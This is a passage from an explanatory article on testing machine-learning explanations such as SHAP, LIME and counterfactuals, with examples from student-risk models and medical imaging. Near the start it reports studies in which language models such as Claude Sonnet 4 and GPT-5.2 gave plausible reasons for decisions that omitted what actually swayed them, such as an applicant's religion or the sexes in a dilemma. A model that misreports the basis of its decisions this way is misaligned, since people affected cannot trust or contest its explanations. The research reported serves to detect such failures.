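| Admission | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | +6.0 |
| Admission | Gemma 3 12B | White-sounding name | −5.8 |

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the applicant's debts as the reason, but approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that application. In admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned influences, largely because it discussed applicants' demographics in its explanations, so its decisions were not necessarily fairer.

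An effect of 3.7 points also means that the sentence about religion left most decisions unchanged. The study shows that stated reasons can omit real influences, but it does not identify which applicants were affected. To investigate one refusal, someone would need to run both versions of that person's application several times.

A model's output can also stay the same when it should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a language model that checks whether answers in health conversations meet a given criterion. When researchers replaced an answer that met the criterion with one that violated it, the verdict reversed, as it should have, in only 37.7% of pairs. Some of the replacement answers may have been faulty. Still, if a verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer meets the criterion, an explanation that gives the criterion as the reason for the verdict is false.

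In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed the labels for what kind of system had written each summary in a pair, but left the summaries the same. The model's verdicts and explanations both shifted towards the labels. The results improved markedly when the model first had to write notes with quotations on each criterion, then score the summaries from those notes alone. A college could try the same procedure with essays, and also remove students' names first.

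The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for decisions and explanations on cases such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. The measure is:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

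If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it removes a third of the errors. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information about how the models produce their outputs.

But much of this benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the measure fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some explanations were badly misleading: all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. In a dilemma about a car that must hit one of two groups, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes,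 it chose to swerve. A student who gets a sensible explanation can't tell whether it is misleading.

Bueno and colleagues also compared SHAP with nine language models, which they prompted to list the ten sentences that most influenced a teaching rating. These lists shared only one or two sentences with SHAP's, but the two methods were explaining different models, so this doesn't show that either was wrong. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful, but their figures are more mixed. The largest average effect, 0.039 points per deleted sentence, came from sentences that the language model Qwen3 235B selected to explain its own rating.

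### A small model trained to explain itself

A language model can also put another method's attributions into words, but this may introduce new mistakes. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) cite an audit in credit scoring in which some of these texts reversed the signs of the attributions. In August 2026 they presented a set of checks for such errors and a small model for learning analytics that produces both an estimate and its explanation.

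Their data cover 9,167 American students from a national survey that began in 2009. The model estimates how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college, which is closer to "Would tutoring help?" than to "Why was I flagged?" Pan and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. A conventional black-box method estimated the effect for each student.
2. A decomposition split each estimate into the average effect, contributions from the student's characteristics, and a remainder.
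3. A large language model turned each decomposition into a paragraph, and software checked the numbers.
4. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about two billion active parameters on roughly 7,300 student records and the matching texts.

The decomposition for one student looked like this:

| Part of the estimate | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average effect | 22.9 |
| Private school | −4.6 |
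| High mathematics achievement | −4.1 |
| Below-average socioeconomic status | +3.8 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +3.1 |
| Combination of mathematics achievement and school climate | −1.6 |
| Remainder | +2.0 |
| Estimated effect for this student | 21.5 |

Unlike SHAP, this method shows how much of a prediction it can't attribute to anything. The finished model runs offline on a laptop, so a school would not have to send student records to an outside company.

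Pan and colleagues tested whether the numbers in the explanations added up and matched the text, whether the cited characteristics were the influential ones, whether the recommendation was right, and whether the model recommended the courses to students the courses would harm. For 1,834 students whose data had been set aside for testing, 98.8% of the explanations passed the check on numbers and text. The small model named the same main characteristic as the original method for 81% of students.

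The recommendations were less reliable. The original method advised 34 of the test students against advanced mathematics, but the small model recommended it to all 1,834. Pan and colleagues also ran simulations with known true effects, including one in which the treatment harmed about 3% of students. In that simulation, the small model trained on realistic estimates recommended the treatment to every student it would clearly harm, even though 99.8% of the model's explanations passed the check on numbers and text.

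The checks also don't show whether the small model's estimate depends on the characteristics it cites, because they don't change any inputs. They only compare the model's text with the decomposition it writes and with the original method's attributions. As in the test for essay graders, researchers could raise the student's socioeconomic status to average, keep everything else the same, and see whether the estimate falls by about 3.8 points.

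## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Explanation software gives little warning when its output is poor. SHAP's attributions add up to the right total even when they mislead, and LIME returns a linear model even when that model fits badly. A college should therefore test an explanation before anyone acts on it. Researchers use four main checks.

| Check | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
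| Faithfulness | Use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to a change, then submit the change | The prediction is badly wrong |
| Stability | Repeat the explanation with a new random seed, slightly different inputs or a retrained model | The main features change although the score hardly does |
| Agreement | Explain the same prediction with another method | The results differ although both methods address the same question |
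| Known ground truth | Explain a model whose formula the tester knows | The explanation credits features that the model ignores |

### Faithfulness

The toy model has only eight cases, so a tester can compare its scores with LIME's for all of them. Below, the wide fit uses all eight cases with equal weight, and the narrow fit uses the example student and the three cases that differ from that student by one feature.

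| Features present | Model's score | Wide fit | Narrow fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.25 | −25 |
| L | 20 | 23.75 | 10 |
| M | 30 | 38.75 | 30 |
| P | 15 | 11.25 | −10 |
| LM | 65 | 61.25 | 65 |
| LP | 25 | 33.75 | 25 |
| MP | 45 | 48.75 | 45 |
| LMP (the example student) | 80 | 71.25 | 80 |

The wide fit gets every score wrong, by 6.25 points on average. The narrow fit is exact for the example student but gives a student with no risk features a score of −25, which is impossible. Matching the four cases it was fitted to doesn't show that the narrow fit is good, because a line with three slopes and a starting value can match any four such cases. A fair test uses other cases, such as the student both logging in and catching up on assignments. The narrow fit predicts −10 for that case, but the model gives 15.

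Still, both fits put all eight cases on the correct side of the threshold of 50, so either would do for someone who only wants to know which students the college flags.

Shapley values can fail the same test. A teacher who subtracted the 22.5 points attributed to the missing login would wrongly expect the student to stay flagged after logging in.

Another common test, which Chen and colleagues ran on loan applicants, removes features in order of their supposed importance. Removing the example student's missing assignments lowers the score from 80 to 25, and then removing the missing login lowers it to 15. Removing part-time enrolment first lowers the score from 80 to 65, and then removing the missing login lowers it to 30. The ranking that starts with missing assignments passes because the score falls faster. However, removing features can create unrealistic cases, as breaking correlations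 can in SHAP.

A variant called "Remove and Retrain" avoids this by training a new model without the top features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often have no access to the underlying model, which rules this test out. The test also examines a different model, which may make up for a missing feature by using a related one.

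### Stability

LIME normally draws its altered copies at random. Suppose it could afford only four cases from the toy model and gave them equal weight. Two random seeds could produce these results:

| Cases drawn | Slope for L | Slope for M | Slope for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, M, LM, LMP | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| None, L, LM, LMP | 10 | 45 | 15 |

The missing login ranks first in one run and last in the other. Each line fits its own four cases perfectly, so the problem is visible only when the two runs are compared. The usual remedy is to use more copies. Krishna and colleagues increased the number until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and settled on 3,000 for LIME on tables with 7 and 20 features.

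Explanations are harder to judge when the inputs change. If the college corrected a mistake in the example student's assignment record, the Shapley value for the missing login would fall from 22.5 to 10. This would not be a fault in the explanation, because the score would also fall by 55 points and the login would no longer interact with missing assignments. A changed explanation is more suspicious when the score barely moves. Stability also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a tool that listed missing assignments first for every student would be perfectly stable.

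Explanations can also change when the model changes, even if the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with matching predictions across 24 datasets. Attributions tended to be similar between models of the same type, but much less similar between a tree-based model and a linear one. A college that switched to another type of model might therefore have to give students new reasons for the same flags. Both sets of reasons could be faithful, because two models can reach the same score from different features.

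Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable learning analytics*, use this kind of comparison to check whether the features that SHAP ranks highly stay the same from one cohort of students to the next. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* explores adversarial training as a way to make explanations more stable. This training changes the model, so it can't help with flags a college has already issued.

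### Agreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they counted as disagreement between explanations and turned the answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position on both lists. Other measures are based on whether a feature moves the prediction in the same direction in both explanations, or on the order of the features.

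Some of these figures can look better than they are. Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top five features, but one of their datasets, which described defendants whom COMPAS had scored, had only seven features. Any two lists of five from seven share at least three, so feature agreement on that dataset could not fall below 60%.

Even so, they found plenty of disagreement among LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, which make 15 pairs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods had almost no correlation when ranking individual pixels.

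Swamy and colleagues compared five explainers on five online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university. For each course, they trained a neural network to predict who would pass, using 42 measures of weekly activity. They sampled 50 students who passed and 50 who failed from each course, covering both confident and uncertain predictions. They explained all 500 predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP, DiCE and CEM.

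The results clustered by explainer rather than by course. The two SHAP methods nearly matched, as two estimates of the same quantity should, and DiCE was fairly close to them. LIME was the furthest from the rest. In a course on digital signal processing, LIME gave weight to only a few features, all from the second half of the course, while CEM also picked out activity in the first week.

This should worry anyone who relies on a single tool, but it doesn't show which tool was wrong. The researchers had to convert very different outputs to a common scale from 0 to 1, dropping the signs of the LIME and SHAP values, and the conversion may have caused some of the clustering. The five networks also had the same design and kinds of input. If they worked in much the same way, the explainer would be the main source of variation.

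### Disagreement over a semester

Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, studied how explanations change as marks arrive. Their data came from 244 students on a data structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, each with 42 assessments in chronological order. They trained a neural network on three semesters and tested it on the 67 students in the fourth. After 24 assessments, the network flagged 19 of the 24 students who went on to get less than a C, and only one of the other 43.

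The researchers explained the predictions at each stage from the fifth assessment onwards using DiCE and Gradient SHAP, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Rank correlation here means Kendall's τ.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Share of assessments in exactly the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP, part of the semester against all of it | Rises from about 0.2 to 0.4 | Near 0 for most of the semester |
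| DiCE, part of the semester against all of it | Rises from about 0.55 to just over 0.6 | About 0.38 for the first 20 assessments |
| Gradient SHAP against DiCE at the same stage | Falls to about 0.2 | Falls to near 0 |

The two methods' rankings became less similar to each other, even as each got closer to its own final version. A correlation of 0.2 means that, ignoring ties, they put about 60% of pairs of assessments in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. The fall in exact matches is weaker evidence of disagreement, because random rankings also match in a smaller share of positions as the list grows. On average, they would match in 20% of positions with 5 assessments and about 2% with 42.

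Lu and colleagues also report that about half of the first 20 assessments ended up in a student's final top 20, and that this measure rises towards 1 by the end of the semester. This is weak evidence of stability, because a random final ranking would put 48% of them there, and the measure must equal 1 once all 42 assessments are in.

DiCE's greater stability may also be partly an artifact of how it orders tied scores. Its importance score for an assessment is the share of counterfactuals that change that assessment's mark. If most counterfactuals change only a few marks, many assessments will tie at zero, and the software may list them in the same order every time.

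Despite the disagreements, both methods gave high importance to Homework 1 to 4 and Homework 6. Lu and colleagues propose using such overlaps to guide help for individual students. If both methods rate the same assessment as important for a student at risk, the instructor focuses help there. If the methods have no important assessments in common, the instructor chooses between the two explanations and can check the choice against the list of important assessments for the whole class.

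The rule makes it less likely that a teacher will act on a quirk of one method. But if each method picked 5 of the first 24 assessments at random, the two lists would still share at least one about 73% of the time. The overlap can also leave out something important. For the example student, it would leave out part-time enrolment, which adds to the score but doesn't affect the flag. A college checking for unfair treatment of part-time students would need to know about that.

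Lu and colleagues warn that agreement between two methods doesn't show causation, because both can pick up statistical patterns that have nothing to do with why students succeed. Both methods explain the same network. If a low mark on Homework 1 is mainly a sign of poor preparation, the network may still use the mark in its prediction, and both methods would then correctly identify it as a factor. An instructor could still reasonably use the overlap to decide which topic to ask the student about, since asking takes little effort.

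### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that included it, and a method that multiplies each gradient by the input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third said that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, and just under a quarter said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

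Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five gave no way to resolve the disagreements. Only two proposed measuring something such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Intuition is a particularly poor guide for choosing between explanations when the purpose is to find faults. If a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look wrong, and people may prefer an unfaithful one that lists sensible features. Showing people both explanations can also cause problems. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) cites user studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust in the whole system.

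### Do the methods answer different questions?

Much of this disagreement may be harmless. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces it to how a method fills in absent features and how it divides interaction effects among features. The toy model shows how much the treatment of interactions matters. All three rows below are exact and use a student with none of the features as the reference.

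| Question | L | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the feature add to the reference student's score by itself? | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| What does it add on average, over all orders? (the Shapley value) | 22.5 | 37.5 | 10 |
| How far would the example student's score fall without it? | 35 | 55 | 15 |

A teacher who saw the three values for the missing login without seeing the questions behind them might think that two were mistakes. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which properties a person wants an explanation to have.

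GRANITE, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, divides people into groups within which the choices matter less. Among students with missing assignments, the toy formula simplifies to 30 + 35L + 15P. No interaction remains, so all three questions have the same answers, 35 points for the missing login and 15 for part-time enrolment. A college could tell the example student that these figures apply to students with missing assignments. Real models may need many groups, and more groups make the explanation harder to read.

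Krishna and colleagues' results for tabular data fit this account fairly well. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Integrated gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the input. But methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, which makes sense because the first pair measures sensitivity to small changes and the second measures contributions to the score.

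For exact calculations of the kind Herbinger and colleagues consider, the two choices explain all the disagreement, because the paper defines disagreement in those terms. They don't explain differences between random seeds or between models. None of these studies measures how much each source contributes in practice. Krishna and colleagues used large enough samples for their explanations to stabilize, so random error probably contributed little to the disagreement they found, and the different-questions reply may explain most of it. But that reply is a weaker defense of using the methods than of the methods themselves, since a teacher who receives one list of features usually isn't told which question it answers.

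### Known ground truth

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so it helps to test them on a case with a known answer. Swamy and colleagues tried this with the digital signal processing course, whose instructor had supplied a map of the prerequisites for each skill. They trained networks to predict whether students would do better than average on the assignments in weeks 5 and 9, then explained the predictions with LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM. They expected the explanations to point to the weeks that taught the prerequisites.

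The explanations only partly matched the map. Week 5 depends on weeks 3 and 4, and all three methods gave some importance to activity in week 4. Week 9 depends on weeks 5 and 6. LIME did not show this, PermutationSHAP gave somewhat more importance to week 6, and CEM found only one moderately important feature in those weeks. Even the week 4 result may not reflect the dependency, because week 4 comes just before week 5 and recent activity tended to matter most.

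The larger difficulty is that the test compares explanations of the network with a map of the course. The network's inputs recorded activity, such as time spent on problems, but did not directly measure performance. The network may have predicted the marks without using the prerequisites, in which case a faithful explanation would have failed the test. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

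A fairer test uses a model whose workings are known, and Swamy and colleagues suggest readable models for future work. A college could fit a short formula to its own student data, leaving out one feature, and check how much importance its explanation tool assigns to that feature. A method meant to show what the model uses should assign it zero. SHAP values that condition on correlations may be nonzero, for the reason Janzing and colleagues identified. Passing this test shows that the tool works on a simple model, which is necessary but doesn't guarantee that it will work on a complicated one.

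### What attributions cannot guarantee

Some attribution methods cannot answer certain questions, however carefully a college tests the methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines the use of attributions to work out how a model behaves close to a particular case, such as whether slightly better attendance would raise or lower a student's predicted risk.

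Suppose a model uses only attendance. It gives a score of 80 to the example student, who attends 60% of classes, and 20 to the reference student, who attends 90%. Any method whose attributions add up to the difference between the two scores must attribute all 60 points to attendance. But the score could fall steadily between 60% and 90% attendance in one such model, and rise to 85 at 70% before falling in another. The attribution is the same for both models, although a small improvement in the example student's attendance would lower the score in the first and raise it in the second.

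The theorem generalises this example. It makes three assumptions:

- **The method:** its attributions add up to the difference from the reference, and features that don't interact get the same attributions as they would separately. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
- **The feature:** it can vary continuously around the person's value, and the reference includes values further away. The proof would also work for features with enough separate values, but not for yes/no features like the toy model's.
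- **The model:** it could be any of a wide range of models, including ones that behave alike near the person and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't.

Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution to tell two kinds of behaviour apart satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent. Both are worst-case values across the possible models. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and by the theorem, no such test can guarantee a better combination.

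A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical performance. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used each explanation method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

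Some people use SHAP's attributions to predict the effects of small changes. These results show that they shouldn't, but not that SHAP divides a score incorrectly. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem does not support.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result. It shows that separate attributions for each feature can't correctly represent very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while attributions for whole groups can. In the toy model, a college could report inactivity as one item, which would also avoid splitting the 25 points for LM.

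Bilodeau and colleagues note that attributions remain reliable for linear models and that gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the most dependable method is to query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a tester wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate of over 90%, so querying works best for specific questions about a few features.

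Whoever controls a model can also manipulate its explanations, so a college that buys predictions should run these checks itself. The college needs only one query to answer a question such as whether logging in would remove the example student's flag.

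## Using explanations to find faults in the model

A model can do well in tests and still make predictions for reasons its developers would reject. Explanations can help developers notice this. But an explanation only gives grounds for suspicion, which someone has to check against data before changing the model.

### From a suspicion to a test

A college has too many predictions to read every explanation, so it should start with the cases most likely to reveal a fault:

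- **Confident errors**, such as students with very high scores who stayed. If several of them share a large attribution, that feature may be misleading the model.
- **Borderline cases**, where a small fault can change the decision. In the toy model, a part-time student with missing assignments scores 45, so one faulty login record would get them flagged.
- **Surprising successes**, meaning correct predictions that nobody could have made from the facts available at the time. The model may have information it shouldn't have.

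The suspicion should be specific enough to test. The college can check whether fewer than 45% of the part-time students who score 45 go on to leave, whereas "the model is too hard on part-time students" is too vague. It should check this on students other than the ones whose explanations prompted the question, because a pattern in a dozen hand-picked cases may be chance. *When Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Cohausz, 2022) similarly treats SHAP and LIME as a first exploratory step with student-success models, before counterfactuals and a causal analysis based on theory.

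| Fault | What an explanation may show | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked information about the outcome | One feature dominates | Find out when staff recorded it, then retrain without it |
| A shortcut that fails elsewhere | Credit for something irrelevant, such as a mark on an image | Add or remove it, and try the model at another institution |
| A stand-in for a protected trait | Credit for a feature that differs between groups | Compare error rates between the groups |
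| Wrong records | A large attribution for an implausible value | Check the original record |

### The model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. When one dataset's patients were compared in pairs, one who died and one who survived, the networks gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But another method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

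The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care their risk is much higher, so a hospital that relied on the model could have sent home the people who most needed treatment. Tests on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

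The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It shows the effect of each feature as a graph and was slightly more accurate than a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it. A readable model can show only the patterns it has learned itself. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains that the 1990s rules did not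 cover chest pain, so nobody noticed that pattern at the time.

One graph also revealed a problem with the records. In the file, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or they had not measured it.

SHAP might have revealed the asthma pattern in a neural network, but only if a doctor had read the explanation and found it odd. Colleges could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a college has always given mentors to students who grew up in foster care, and few of these students drop out. A model trained on the college's records would rate them as low risk for dropping out. If the college then gave mentors only to students the model flagged as high risk, students from foster care would lose the help that had kept them enrolled.

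### Chest X-rays and the marks of the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table shows how often the network scored an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without.

| Test images | Correctly ranked pairs |
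|---|---|
| Both training hospitals together | 93.1% |
| Mount Sinai only | 80.5% |
| NIH only | 73.3% |
| Indiana, which supplied no training images | 81.5% |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital made pneumonia much easier to predict. Ranking the images by hospital alone was right for 86.1% of pairs.

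A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. Heat maps of its calculations highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

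These heat maps explained the hospital detector, not the pneumonia model. Zech and colleagues found better evidence that pneumonia models rely on which hospital an image came from by changing how common pneumonia was in the images from each training hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, a new model did about as well on images from those hospitals (73.9%) as on images from Indiana (73.2%). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 89.9% on images from the training hospitals and 64.1% on images from Indiana.

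*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the test data often contain such shortcuts too, so ordinary testing tends to miss them. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals.

### Leaks and shortcuts in educational models

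Paz (2025), in *When Administrative Networks Fail*, found a leak in a model of dropout among 1,343 civil engineering students in Argentina. The first version's perfect scores were implausible, so Paz checked how each feature related to dropout, without using an explanation tool, and found two that contained information from after the prediction date. One recorded whether the student had graduated, and the other whether the student was still enrolled. None of the enrolled students had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the rest.

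However, the top-ranked feature in the corrected model is also suspect. It is the date of the student's last activity, and it is three times as important as the next feature. If the date comes from the full record, it too reveals the outcome, because activity stops when a student leaves. Paz's rule was to use only information from the first three semesters, so the date may be harmless. Recalculating it from those semesters and retraining the model would settle the question. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* warns about similar features, such as a total number of enrolled terms that includes later terms.

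SHAP can reveal data leakage that an accuracy score doesn't show. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of water-quality monitoring, SHAP attributed 99.7% of the total importance to the columns that defined the labels and to altered copies of those columns, so the model was mostly reconstructing the rule that had produced the labels.

In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used explanations to identify a possible fault in essay graders, then tested for it. They applied integrated gradients to three neural graders. In a sample essay, one grader gave no credit to any word after the first 30% of the text, and another gave most of the credit to markers that separate pieces of text. The researchers suspected that a few words determined the score, whatever their context. To test this, they deleted the words with the lowest attributions.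 Removing 40% of the words this way changed one grader's scores by less than 1%. They also found that adding three words to a 350-word essay could change the score by 50%.

Testing a suspected fault can show that the model does not have it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined six language models as graders and found that longer answers to the same question got higher marks because they met more of the marking criteria. The rank correlations between length and marks, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across the six models, could be mistaken for a bias towards length. But when the study compared writers with different habits, those who wrote about 520 characters per answer averaged 0.868 out of 1, and those who wrote about 230 averaged 0.875.

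### Experiments with planted faults

Nobody knows all the faults in a real model, so researchers plant one and see whether explanations reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same tag, stripes or blur to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time.

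When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution methods usually highlighted the tag, but they did poorly with the blur. They also highlighted the tag for models that didn't rely on it. On dog photographs with a tag, the researchers compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, scoring a perfect match as 1. The four methods' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it.

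Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
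|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad attributions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less willing to recommend the faulty model, but their ratings fell only to the middle of the scale. The only group that rejected the model had received a warning and seen scores for named concepts. That method requires someone to think of the concept "tag" first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing shortcuts that nobody suspects.

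Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, investigated the false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images: one with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without watermarks. The first networks used the watermark, because the share of pairs they ranked correctly fell from 92% to 79% when it no longer indicated the animal. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had indicated the animal in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures.

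The highlighting was partly right, since networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them. But it could not show which networks had learned the shortcut. Comparing each network's predictions with and without the watermark would have shown this.

Some newer methods replace the human reader with an automatic rule. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much a model relies on images versus text, and flags unusual cases. It caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts without false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81% of the text shortcuts, but wrongly flagged 4.4% of sound cases on one dataset and 6.7% on another. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) detected 79% of the datasets with a planted shortcut, and could be relevant to records of students' clicks.

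These rates may be too optimistic for real faults, which can be subtler than planted ones. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier studies of text for testing only extreme shortcuts.

### Suppressor variables

An odd-looking feature isn't always a fault. Suppose a college predicts exam results from coursework, which one of two markers grades. The lenient marker's marks match the exam results exactly, and the strict marker takes off 10 points. These four students are equally common:

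| Exam result | Marker's deduction | Coursework mark |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 80 | 10 | 70 |

Knowing only who marked the coursework doesn't help to predict the exam result, because the average result is 70 for both markers' students. But the best model adds the deduction back to the mark, which predicts every result correctly. For the student with a mark of 50, SHAP compares both features with the class average and attributes −15 points to the mark and +5 to the deduction. A teacher might conclude from the +5 that strict marking improves exam results, when the model is only correcting for the strict marking.

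The deduction is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no link of its own to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may still have to adjust the reading for the patient's age.

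Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use attributions to check a model assume that any feature with an attribution is associated with the outcome. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all highlight features that are not. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might therefore reject a good model because it uses age. Faithfulness tests that remove features would not prevent this mistake, because removing the suppressor does make predictions worse. Readable models have the same problem, since the teacher could misread even a formula as simple as "mark plus deduction".

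This is a strong objection to treating a surprising attribution as proof of a fault, but a weaker one to SHAP as a description of the model, since the model does apply the deduction. The college can investigate by comparing exam results for the two markers, then checking whether predictions get worse without the deduction. If the results don't differ but the predictions get worse, the feature may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with another feature.

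Protected traits can be suppressors too. If part-time students normally log in less often, a model might use part-time enrolment to avoid penalising them for a week with few logins. Removing that feature to make the model fairer would then raise their risk scores.

### Does the toy model treat part-time students unfairly?

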